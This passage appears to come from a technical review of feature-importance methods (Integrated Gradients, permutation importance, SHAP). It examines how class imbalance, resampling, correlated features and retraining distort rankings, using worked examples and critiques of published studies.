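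On Criteo, the new baseline did come close in a trained network, but so did the all-zero baseline, which fits poorly with their claim that zero is also biased. The mean and the other baselines they tried leaned towards "no click". When they used each baseline to select features, the results were similar for large sets of features, and the new baseline did better for small ones. This is the most direct evidence for the new baseline, but they did not vary the share of clicks, so it doesn't show that class imbalance caused the difference.

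They compared the whole method with permutation importance and three gate-based methods on Criteo, Avazu and iFly-AD, an advertising dataset with 245 features. After selecting features, they retrained four kinds of model. The results for two of them on Avazu, which has 24 features in their version, are typical of how small the differences were:

| Model | Measure | All features | Permutation importance | FairFS |
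|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFM | AUC | 0.7929 | 0.7931 | 0.7932 |
| DeepFM | Features kept | 24 | 23 | 20 |
| FM | AUC | 0.7828 | 0.7832 | 0.7835 |
| FM | Features kept | 24 | 23 | 17 |

FM is a simpler model that combines features only in pairs. The gains over permutation importance are 0.0001 and 0.0003, below the 0.001 that Wang and colleagues call significant. The largest relative improvements in AUC they report are 0.20%, 0.22% and 0.35% on the three datasets. The stronger result is that FairFS removed more features without losing accuracy. It was also much faster than permutation importance.

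They also ran a one-week test on a commercial advertising platform, with 5% of the traffic in each group. For click prediction, FairFS removed 23% of the features. Revenue per thousand ads was 1.35% higher than with features chosen by AutoField, one of the gate-based methods, and the response time was 20% shorter. For predicting purchases and similar actions, FairFS removed 40% of the features, revenue did not change, and the response time fell by 5.4%. Like Bilibili's live test of LeAP, this is evidence that the method works for the company, but the test did not include permutation importance, so it cannot show whether a rare class distorts permutation importance scores.

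### When the model has not learned the rare class

A low score for a feature of the rare class may correctly reflect how little the network uses it. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) describes how networks trained on imbalanced data first fit the majority and only later begin to use features of the minority. This happens because training adjusts the weights according to the average loss over rows. If 1% of rows are fraudulent, they initially have little influence on that average. If training stops early, the network may barely use a feature that is essential for detecting fraud.

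Changing the baseline or averaging IG within each class would not help here. The first thing to check is how well the model ranks or detects the rare class on new data, just as the first check for a missing interaction is whether the network learned it.

### Balanced backgrounds for SHAP

Most of the other experiments on class imbalance tested SHAP, so they apply to IG only by analogy and to permutation importance even less. The closest parallel to IG is in the background data, the rows that SHAP uses as its baseline.

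Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, studied a network that predicts whether intensive-care patients will die in hospital. The data covered 44,918 patients, of whom 8.8% died, and 21 features such as age and blood measurements. They calculated SHAP scores with a background containing 8.8% deaths and then with one containing 50%. They also tried balancing the set of patients whose predictions they explained, which changes whose scores go into the global average.

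To test the rankings, they trained new networks on only the highest-ranked features and measured the AUC:

| Features used | Original data | Both sets balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 0.733 | 0.747 |
| Top 4 | 0.756 | 0.770 |
| Top 5 | 0.772 | 0.775 |
| Top 7 | 0.793 | 0.800 |
| Top 9 | 0.812 | 0.812 |
| Top 12 | 0.821 | 0.821 |

The gains are modest and mostly disappear once the network has nine or more features. Partial balancing sometimes made performance worse. With 40% deaths in both sets, the top five features reached only 0.763. If imbalance were the main problem, removing most of it should have helped, so some of these differences may be due to which patients happened to be in each sample.

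Liu and colleagues also plotted each feature's scores against its values and marked 14 points that did not follow the general trend. Balancing the background removed 11 of them, and balancing the explained patients removed two more. Liu and colleagues interpret most of these points as noise caused by imbalance. But such points can also come from a feature interaction, so a plot with fewer of them is not necessarily more accurate.

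The effect was smaller with Gradient SHAP than with Deep SHAP, which the main analysis used. Gradient SHAP is similar to IG because it averages gradients between the input and many random baselines. Its result is therefore the study's best hint about how IG might behave, though a single dataset and network provide only limited evidence.

### Masking can push predictions towards one class

SHAP and similar methods remove features by replacing them with stand-in values, which may look like evidence for a class. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a network that finds tumours in brain scans. Blacking out irrelevant parts of a scan changed the prediction to "healthy" although the tumour was still visible. Over many scans, masking shifted predictions systematically towards "healthy" rather than making them randomly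 worse.

Comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and unmasked inputs shows how much masking shifts its predictions. MCal corrects this shift without changing the model. It applies a linear formula to the model's outputs, fitted so that predictions on masked inputs match those on the originals as closely as possible. On medical images, text and tables, MCal reduced the shift, often by more than retraining the whole model did. On the brain scans, SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple model to the outputs on masked inputs) also got better with MCal at picking out features that are enough to sustain the prediction.

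The formula uses only the outputs, so it can't distinguish a mask over an irrelevant corner from one over the tumour itself. If the mask covers the tumour, "healthy" would be a reasonable answer, but the correction would make it less likely. The scores also describe the corrected model instead of the original one.

Sridhar and colleagues did not test IG or permutation importance, and a shift towards one class need not come from imbalance in the training data. But an analyst can use their measurement by running the model on an IG baseline, or on shuffled rows, and checking which classes it predicts. Suppose two features are always equal, both are 1 in 1% of payments, and a model flags a payment only when both are 1. Shuffling one feature reduces the share of flagged payments from 1% to 0.01%. Almost all of the resulting errors are in the rare class, as in Janitza and colleagues' explanation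 of the forests.

### Tests of Integrated Gradients that work for only one class

Replacement values can also distort the tests researchers use to judge importance scores. A common test replaces the highest-scoring parts of an input and checks whether the prediction changes. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to IG and four other methods, using four datasets of measurements over time and two kinds of network.

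They replaced up to half of the time points, once starting with the highest-scoring points and once with the lowest. The result is the average difference in predicted probability between the two orders. A value of 1 would be perfect, and 0 means the order made no difference. They then subtracted a penalty, which for two classes is half the gap between the classes' average results.

When each class has the same number of rows, the average minus half the gap between the classes equals the result for the worse class. Baer and colleagues sampled 300 rows from each class, so their adjusted results are those of the worse class. For IG on the FordA dataset, with one of the networks and zeros as replacement values, the ordinary result was 0.173 and the adjusted one 0.000, which means the test gave about 0.35 for one class and zero for the other. On FordB, the ordinary result was 0.091 and the adjusted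 one 0.013.

The same pattern appeared with Gradient SHAP and occlusion, which scores a point by blanking it out, so it isn't evidence that IG fails for one of the classes. Baer and colleagues think the networks associate the replacement values with a particular class. If a network associates zeros with class 0, replacing points in a class 0 input with zeros won't change the prediction, however good the scores are.

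The average depends on the mix of classes, so class imbalance can change the result. With the FordA figures, IG would get a result of about 0.31 on a test set with 90% of its rows in the responsive class and about 0.03 on one with 10%, even though the scores themselves would be identical. Reporting the result for each class, with more than one replacement value, would show this effect.

### Resampling the training data

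Many analysts deal with a rare class by changing the training data. They duplicate rare rows, discard common ones, or use SMOTE, which creates artificial rare rows by interpolating between real ones. Bayes' rule shows what should happen to the scores in the ideal case. If $\pi$ is the share of positive rows, the odds that a row with features $x$ is positive are

$$\frac{P(y=1\mid x)}{P(y=0\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid y=1)}{P(x\mid y=0)}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

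Duplicating or discarding rows at random changes only the last factor. A model that learns the new probabilities exactly therefore has the same log-odds as before plus a constant, which is about 4.6 when $\pi$ goes from 1% to 50%. A constant has zero gradient, so IG scores for the log-odds don't change if the baseline stays the same. Permutation scores based on AUC don't change on the same test rows either, because the predictions keep the same order.

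IG scores for the probability do change. In the earlier example with risks of 5.5% and 0.5%, the feature raises the probability by 0.05. After balancing, the risks become 85% and 33%, a difference of 0.52, so the feature's score is about ten times as large even though the evidence in the feature is the same.

In practice, SMOTE does more than add a constant, because it changes the distribution of features within the rare class. Discarding common rows can also leave very little data. One dataset in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) had 70 negative rows for every positive one, and discarding common rows left only about 50 rows for training.

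Most experiments on how resampling affects importance scores concern SHAP. Liu trained boosted decision trees on data about 1,000 loan applicants, with and without SMOTE, and found a correlation of 0.96 between the two SHAP rankings of 48 features. SMOTE changed the ranking little in this dataset, but 30% of the rows were already in the rarer class, so there was little imbalance to correct.

*Effects of Class Imbalance Countermeasures on Interpretability* concludes that only feature selection and cost-sensitive training preserve interpretability. Cost-sensitive training gives errors on the rare class more weight. For an ideal model, this weighting has the same effect on the log-odds as duplicating rows, and it creates no artificial data. Weighting is a sensible default for anyone who plans to interpret the scores.

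Whether a treatment looks harmful also depends on the measure of harm. In *How Class Imbalance Treatments Distort SHAP Attribution Fidelity*, Kara ranked six treatments in simulations using several measures of error in the SHAP scores. Measures based on the order of the features produced similar rankings, with rank correlations of at least 0.47. Their correlations with measures based on the size of the errors were only between −0.20 and 0.33. A treatment can therefore keep the features in the right order while getting the sizes of their scores wrong.

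A comparison before and after resampling also needs a control, because training the same model twice on the original data can change the ranking. This is a particular concern when one class is rare. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports a simulation in which the number of feature pairs with an unstable order rose from 7 of 20 with balanced classes to all 20 at a class ratio of 1 to 5.

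## Why do correlated features and retraining change the ranking?

Height and weight tend to rise together, so a dataset of adults contains almost nobody who is 195 cm tall and weighs 45 kg. Shuffling the weight column creates many rows with such unlikely combinations. The model still makes a prediction for each one, although it had almost no similar examples to learn from. The permutation score therefore depends partly on how the model extrapolates beyond its training data.

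An extreme example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that height and weight, both rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, are equal in every row, and that the label equals height. Model A outputs height. Model B outputs six times height minus five times weight. Both predict every real row perfectly, but their permutation scores under squared error are very different:

| Model | Error on real rows | Shuffle height | Shuffle weight | Shuffle both together |
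|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: height | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B: 6 × height − 5 × weight | 0 | 72 | 50 | 2 |

The models differ only on combinations of height and weight that never occur, and shuffling one column creates those combinations. Shuffling both columns together creates none, so the two models get the same score. Real features are rarely this closely related. If some people were heavy for their height, model B would make large errors on them, so training would be unlikely to produce it.

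### Forests and networks in empty regions

In *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) tested how extrapolation affects rankings. They simulated 2,000 rows with ten features, where the label was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, and the first two had a correlation of either 0 or 0.9. With no correlation, random forests, small neural networks and linear regressions all ranked the features correctly. With a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked the two correlated features above the other three with the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. The linear regressions still ranked them correctly, because the label depends linearly on the features, so a linear model fitted to this data is also accurate where there is no data.

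A smaller simulation shows how a forest can give an irrelevant feature a positive score. The label depends only on $x_1$, but $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. No training row has a high $x_1$ and a low $x_2$. When a shuffle creates such a row, each tree predicts the average label of the training rows in the same leaf. In some trees those rows have high values of both features, and in others low values of both. Lowering $x_2$ can therefore lower the prediction, which gives $x_2$ a positive score. Networks have a different problem in the regions without data. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on such data, the networks' predictions varied much more in those regions than near the data.

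More data helped when the correlation was weak. When it was strong, the correlated features still ranked too high with 5,000 rows.

### Keeping the shuffled rows realistic

One remedy is conditional permutation, which replaces a person's weight with one that is plausible for someone of that height. Another is to retrain the model after removing or shuffling the feature, which avoids evaluating a model on rows unlike its training data. Hooker and Mentch found that these methods gave the same feature ranking in their simulation. All of them need extra work, either to train more models or to estimate how each feature depends on the others, as Hooker and Mentch note in the 2021 version of the paper, written with Zhou.

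These remedies also change what the score measures. For a sum of two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.9, conditional permutation lowers each feature's score from 2 to 0.38 because the features are largely redundant. This happens even with the exact formula and no extrapolation error. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, Hooker and Mentch found that temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation but low when they shuffled it and retrained the forest. The low rank doesn't show that temperature has little effect on cycling, since columns such as season and month carry some of the same information.

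Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose a practical form of conditional permutation:

1. Convert each column to a bell curve, keeping its values in the same order.
2. Predict weight from the other features, and record how far each person's weight is from the prediction.
3. Shuffle these deviations across people and add them to the predictions.
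4. Convert the results back to the original scale.

A tall person then gets the weight expected for their height plus another person's deviation. Earlier versions shuffled the deviations without converting the columns, which could produce values outside the range of the data. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if the converted columns follow a multivariate normal distribution.

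They repeated Hooker and Mentch's simulation. For the two correlated features, the correct conditional score is 0.033, compared with 0.167 when they are independent. The new method came close to the correct scores for linear regressions and networks, but varied more for forests. They also tried two scores based on small changes to a feature, which keep each row near a real one. One ranked the features wrongly, and the other gave the correlated features the same importance as independent ones.

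Their most striking result comes from a dataset of 506 areas around Boston, where the label is the typical house price. They fitted a linear regression that included products of pairs of features. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the squared error by about 220, while always guessing the average price would give an error of only 84, the variance of the prices. With the new method, the feature's score fell to 0.72. SHAP had the same problem because it combines values from different rows. In one calculation, the model predicted a price of −1,000 for a house worth 8.8 (in thousands of dollars).

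The other models are harder to judge. Borgonovo and colleagues describe the overall effect of extrapolation on their network as low, but they also report that its score for access to highways was about four times as high without the restriction. Redundancy alone could explain that difference, because in a sum of two features with a correlation of 0.87, the ordinary score is four times the conditional one even if the model is exactly right everywhere.

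### Checking for extrapolation first

Conditional permutation can be slow on large datasets, so *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) proposes a test of whether a random forest needs it. The test adds a column of random numbers before training. For each shuffled row, it measures the average distance to the training rows that share its final branches in the trees. If shuffling a real feature moves rows further from these training rows than shuffling the random column does, the forest is probably extrapolating.

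They tested this on sums of eight features with 500 rows. When two features had a correlation of 0.75, their p-values were about 0.0001, while the median p-value for each independent feature was well above 0.5. In another simulation, six of the features formed two groups of three, with a correlation of 0.75 within each group. Ordinary permutation ranked the two independent features last, and conditional permutation ranked them first. All eight would have tied under ordinary permutation if the model had been the exact formula, so the way the forest fitted the data must have lowered the independent features' ranking.

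Foote and Krizanc treat the conditional score as the true importance, which can exaggerate the error in the ordinary score. In their two-feature simulation, the exact formula gives each correlated feature an ordinary score of 2 and a conditional score of 0.875, so a gap between the two scores doesn't prove extrapolation. The distance test gives more direct evidence, but it stops working with many features because all distances become similar. In datasets with 50 to 150 rows, its p-values rose steadily as the number of features grew from 10 to 250. Foote and Krizanc suggest combining the features into a few groups first.

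In one of their simulations, the first two features lie on a circle, with $x_1 = \sin\theta$ and $x_2 = \cos\theta$. Their correlation is zero, but knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. The distance test still worked. Borgonovo and colleagues' method would not help, because the best prediction of $x_1$ from $x_2$ is always zero. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so shuffling the deviations from that prediction is the same as shuffling the feature.

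### Integrated Gradients away from the data

The circle is also a problem for Integrated Gradients (IG). With the average row as the baseline, the path starts at $(0,0)$ and crosses the empty middle of the circle, reaching real data only at its end. Suppose one model outputs $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and another always outputs 1, so both output 1 on every real row. At the input $(0.6, 0.8)$, IG gives scores of 0.36 and 0.64 for the first model, and 0 and 0 for the second. The scores differ only because the models differ where there is no data. Images have a similar problem, because a path from an all-black baseline passes through very dark copies of the picture that may never have appeared in training.

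A variant of IG could use a curved path that follows the data, or start from a realistic row close to the input. Completeness would still hold. A nearby baseline can also avoid one assumption of Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem, that part of the baseline lies outside the region the user asks about. But the scores then account only for the difference from a similar row, not from a neutral reference point.

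Keeping the path on the data is not enough when features are strongly correlated. In the example with height and weight, the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ contains only realistic combinations, yet IG gives scores of 1 and 0 for model A, and 6 and −5 for model B. The gradient for height depends on changing height alone, which produces unrealistic combinations even from a realistic starting point. A local path helps only if the data near it vary enough in each direction to determine the gradients.

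### Why retraining can reverse the order

Fisher and colleagues point out that equally accurate models can rely on different features, and this is especially true when features are correlated. In the example, a third model, C, that outputs weight would fit as well as model A, but both IG and permutation importance would rank height first for A and weight first for C.

In boosted decision trees, a chance choice early in training can give one of two correlated features a lasting advantage. If the first tree splits on height, it removes much of the error that weight could have explained, so the later trees, which correct the remaining errors, are less likely to split on weight. *The Attribution Impossibility*, by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, derives a formula in which the feature chosen first gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many splits as its partner, where $\rho$ is their correlation, or 5.3 times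 as many at a correlation of 0.9. In their simulations the ratio was only 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees of depth three, so the formula greatly overstates the imbalance. Random forests should have less of this problem because their trees train independently and the differences tend to average out.

Caraker and colleagues also prove that no ranking of such features can have all three of these properties:

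- It is faithful, meaning that it matches the importance scores of each model.
- It is stable, meaning that it stays the same when someone retrains the model.
- It is complete, meaning that it puts every pair of features in order. (This is unrelated to the completeness of IG.)

To prove this, suppose height has the higher score in one model and weight has the higher score in another. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, say height above weight. Because the ranking is stable, it must also put height above weight for the second model, so it isn't faithful to that model, which relies more on weight. Putting weight above height would make the ranking unfaithful to the first model for the same reason.

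The theorem covers IG, permutation importance and any other score because its proof doesn't depend on how the scores are calculated, so it reveals little about any particular method. Its only claim is that one fixed order cannot match two opposite orders. Correlation alone doesn't determine how often equally good models rank features in opposite orders. In data on 32,581 loans, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important and their order never became unstable. Retraining is likely to reverse the order of correlated features only if they also have similar importance.

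### How often the order changes

Caraker and colleagues measured this on a breast-cancer dataset with 569 samples and 30 measurements of cell nuclei, which form 435 pairs. They trained many models with different random seeds and called a pair unstable if its flip rate was above 10%. TreeSHAP calculates exact SHAP scores for tree models, while KernelSHAP approximates them for any model.

| Model and score | Unstable pairs | Share |
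|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, TreeSHAP | 180 of 435 | 41% |
| Boosted trees, permutation importance | 396 of 435 | 91% |
| Small neural networks, KernelSHAP | 380 of 435 | 87% |

The largest perimeter and largest area of the nuclei have a correlation of 0.98, and their order in the ranking reversed in 48% of comparisons between boosted models. Using a single model to decide which of the two is the more important predictor is therefore little better than chance.

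For the networks, most of the instability came from retraining. When Caraker and colleagues kept one network fixed and changed only the random rows that KernelSHAP uses as its background, 11% of pairs were unstable. This fell to 4% with 200 background rows instead of 50. A similar control for permutation importance would repeat the shuffles on one fixed model. Without it, the 91% is weak evidence that the models themselves disagreed so often, because many features may have scores so close to zero that random shuffles can reorder them.

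The flip rates under TreeSHAP and permutation importance have a correlation of 0.46, which suggests a moderate common cause. Caraker and colleagues also report that 97% of the pairs that were unstable under TreeSHAP were unstable under permutation importance, and they take this as evidence that correlated features cause the instability in both methods. This overlap is less informative than the correlation because 91% of all pairs were unstable under permutation importance, which made a large overlap almost inevitable.

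In some of these experiments, each seed also changed which rows went into the training and test sets. In a separate comparison, using the same split for every model reduced the number of unstable pairs under TreeSHAP from 162 to 102. Caraker and colleagues attribute the difference to the changing test rows, but the training rows changed as well. Much of the instability remained when only the seed changed.

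They also surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 boosted models on each. In 68% of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features was unstable under TreeSHAP. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. Part of this increase is expected, because a dataset with more features has more pairs that could be unstable.

### Does a rare class make retraining less reliable?

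The simulation with different class ratios used ten features in two groups of five, with a correlation of 0.8 inside each group. Caraker and colleagues trained 30 models at each ratio and counted unstable pairs within the groups:

| Class ratio | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 7 of 20 |
| 1 to 3 | 19 of 20 |
| 1 to 5 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 to 10 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 to 20 | 20 of 20 |

Caraker and colleagues argue that a small minority class provides less information, so more models can fit the data almost equally well while using different features. This is plausible, but they don't say whether the total number of rows stayed the same. If it did, greater imbalance also meant fewer minority examples, as in Janitza and colleagues' simulation. Keeping the number of minority rows fixed and adding majority rows would separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of having fewer minority examples.

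In another of their simulations, with a correlation of 0.9, deleting 10% of the values at random raised the number of unstable pairs from 12 to all 20. This suggests that losing information alone can make rankings unstable. Analysts with a rare class can therefore expect unstable rankings among correlated features, but the cause may be a shortage of examples rather than the imbalance itself.

### Retraining and Integrated Gradients

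None of these figures measures IG, but *Agree to Disagree* (2021) tested it by training deep networks of the same design with different random seeds, data orders and training settings. Changing any of these left very little consistency in IG or SHAP explanations. Support vector machines, which involve much less randomness in training, gave highly consistent explanations. This is good evidence that retraining can change IG explanations, but the paper doesn't report flip rates for a global ranking of correlated features.

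*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) gives a theoretical reason why retraining can change the ranking. It proves that two models can predict the same labels and still have arbitrarily different gradients almost everywhere. A label depends only on which side of the decision boundary an output falls, so models that predict the same labels can still have different outputs. Two networks with exactly the same output everywhere would have the same gradients and the same IG scores. In experiments, changing the random seed or removing a single training row changed the networks' importance scores.

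*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) reports a stability score for IG under "model evolution", but its numbers are poor evidence about retraining. The researchers calculated the score from successive checkpoints of a network during training, rather than by training it again from scratch. Their results also include a negative average distance between SHAP explanations, which is impossible under their own definition.

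### Averaging over models and reporting ties

Leaving some pairs of features unranked avoids the problem the theorem describes. Caraker and colleagues recommend training about 25 models, averaging each feature's importance over them, and reporting a tie when the difference between two features is small compared with its uncertainty. In simulations with correlations between 0.5 and 0.9, averaging reduced the flip rate from 16–19% to 3–4%. Leaving pairs unranked whenever their confidence intervals overlapped reduced it to 0.2–3%, but only about half of the pairs could then be ranked.

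The cost is 25 times the training. Caraker and colleagues suggest starting with five models and adding more only if some pairs remain unclear, which they estimate would take about 12 models on average. Features with nearly equal importance need many more. To get the order of two features right 95% of the time, the number of models must be at least

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the average difference between their scores and $\sigma$ is how much that difference varies from model to model. For the perimeter and area of the nuclei, this gives about 120 models.

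In their experiment on that pair, averaging fewer models appears to be enough for a stable order. The flip rate was 45% for single models and for averages of ten, 30% for averages of 25, and zero for averages of 50. But they had only 50 models in total. If every average of 50 used all of them, the average was the same each time and the order couldn't flip. Even a reliable order may not matter much here, since the two features' average scores were close, at 0.940 and 0.901.

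Averaging over seeds also cannot correct a bias that all the models share. In *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025) simulated a label equal to $x_1 + x_2$ plus noise. These two features had a correlation of 0.5, and three irrelevant features each had a correlation of 0.8 with both of them. Random forests gave the irrelevant features the highest Gini importance on average over 1,000 simulations. This makes sense because each irrelevant feature has a covariance of 1.6 with the label, compared with 1.5 for $x_1$ and $x_2$, so it often looks like the better choice for a split.

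Their remedy changes training by reweighting the rows before a tree considers a feature for a split, to make that feature roughly independent of the others. This improved the importance scores in their simulations. However, stronger reweighting leaves fewer rows with much influence, so the user has to give up some accuracy to get better scores.

When an analyst averages IG scores across retrained models, the result depends on whether they take absolute values before or after averaging. Suppose half of the models output 6 × height − 5 × weight and the other half output 6 × weight − 5 × height. For a person with a value of 1 for both, the absolute scores average 5.5 for each feature. The signed scores average 0.5, which is also what IG gives for the average of the models' outputs. Averaging the signed scores cancels the arbitrary part of each model. Averaging permutation scores does not, because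 they average 61 for each feature, whereas the averaged model gives each a score of 0.5.

An average over retrained models describes what a training procedure tends to produce, which is useful to a scientist studying the data. It doesn't explain a decision by the one model a bank has deployed, since that model may rely almost entirely on height. The bank's analyst can instead report the deployed model's own scores and warn that the order within a correlated group may change after retraining.

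A score for the whole group is often more reliable than a score for either feature alone. Shuffling height and weight together gives 2 for every model in these examples, and their signed IG scores always add up to the same total. An engineer choosing which columns to keep can first test whether the model needs the group, then retrain with only one of the group's features and check whether the error rises.
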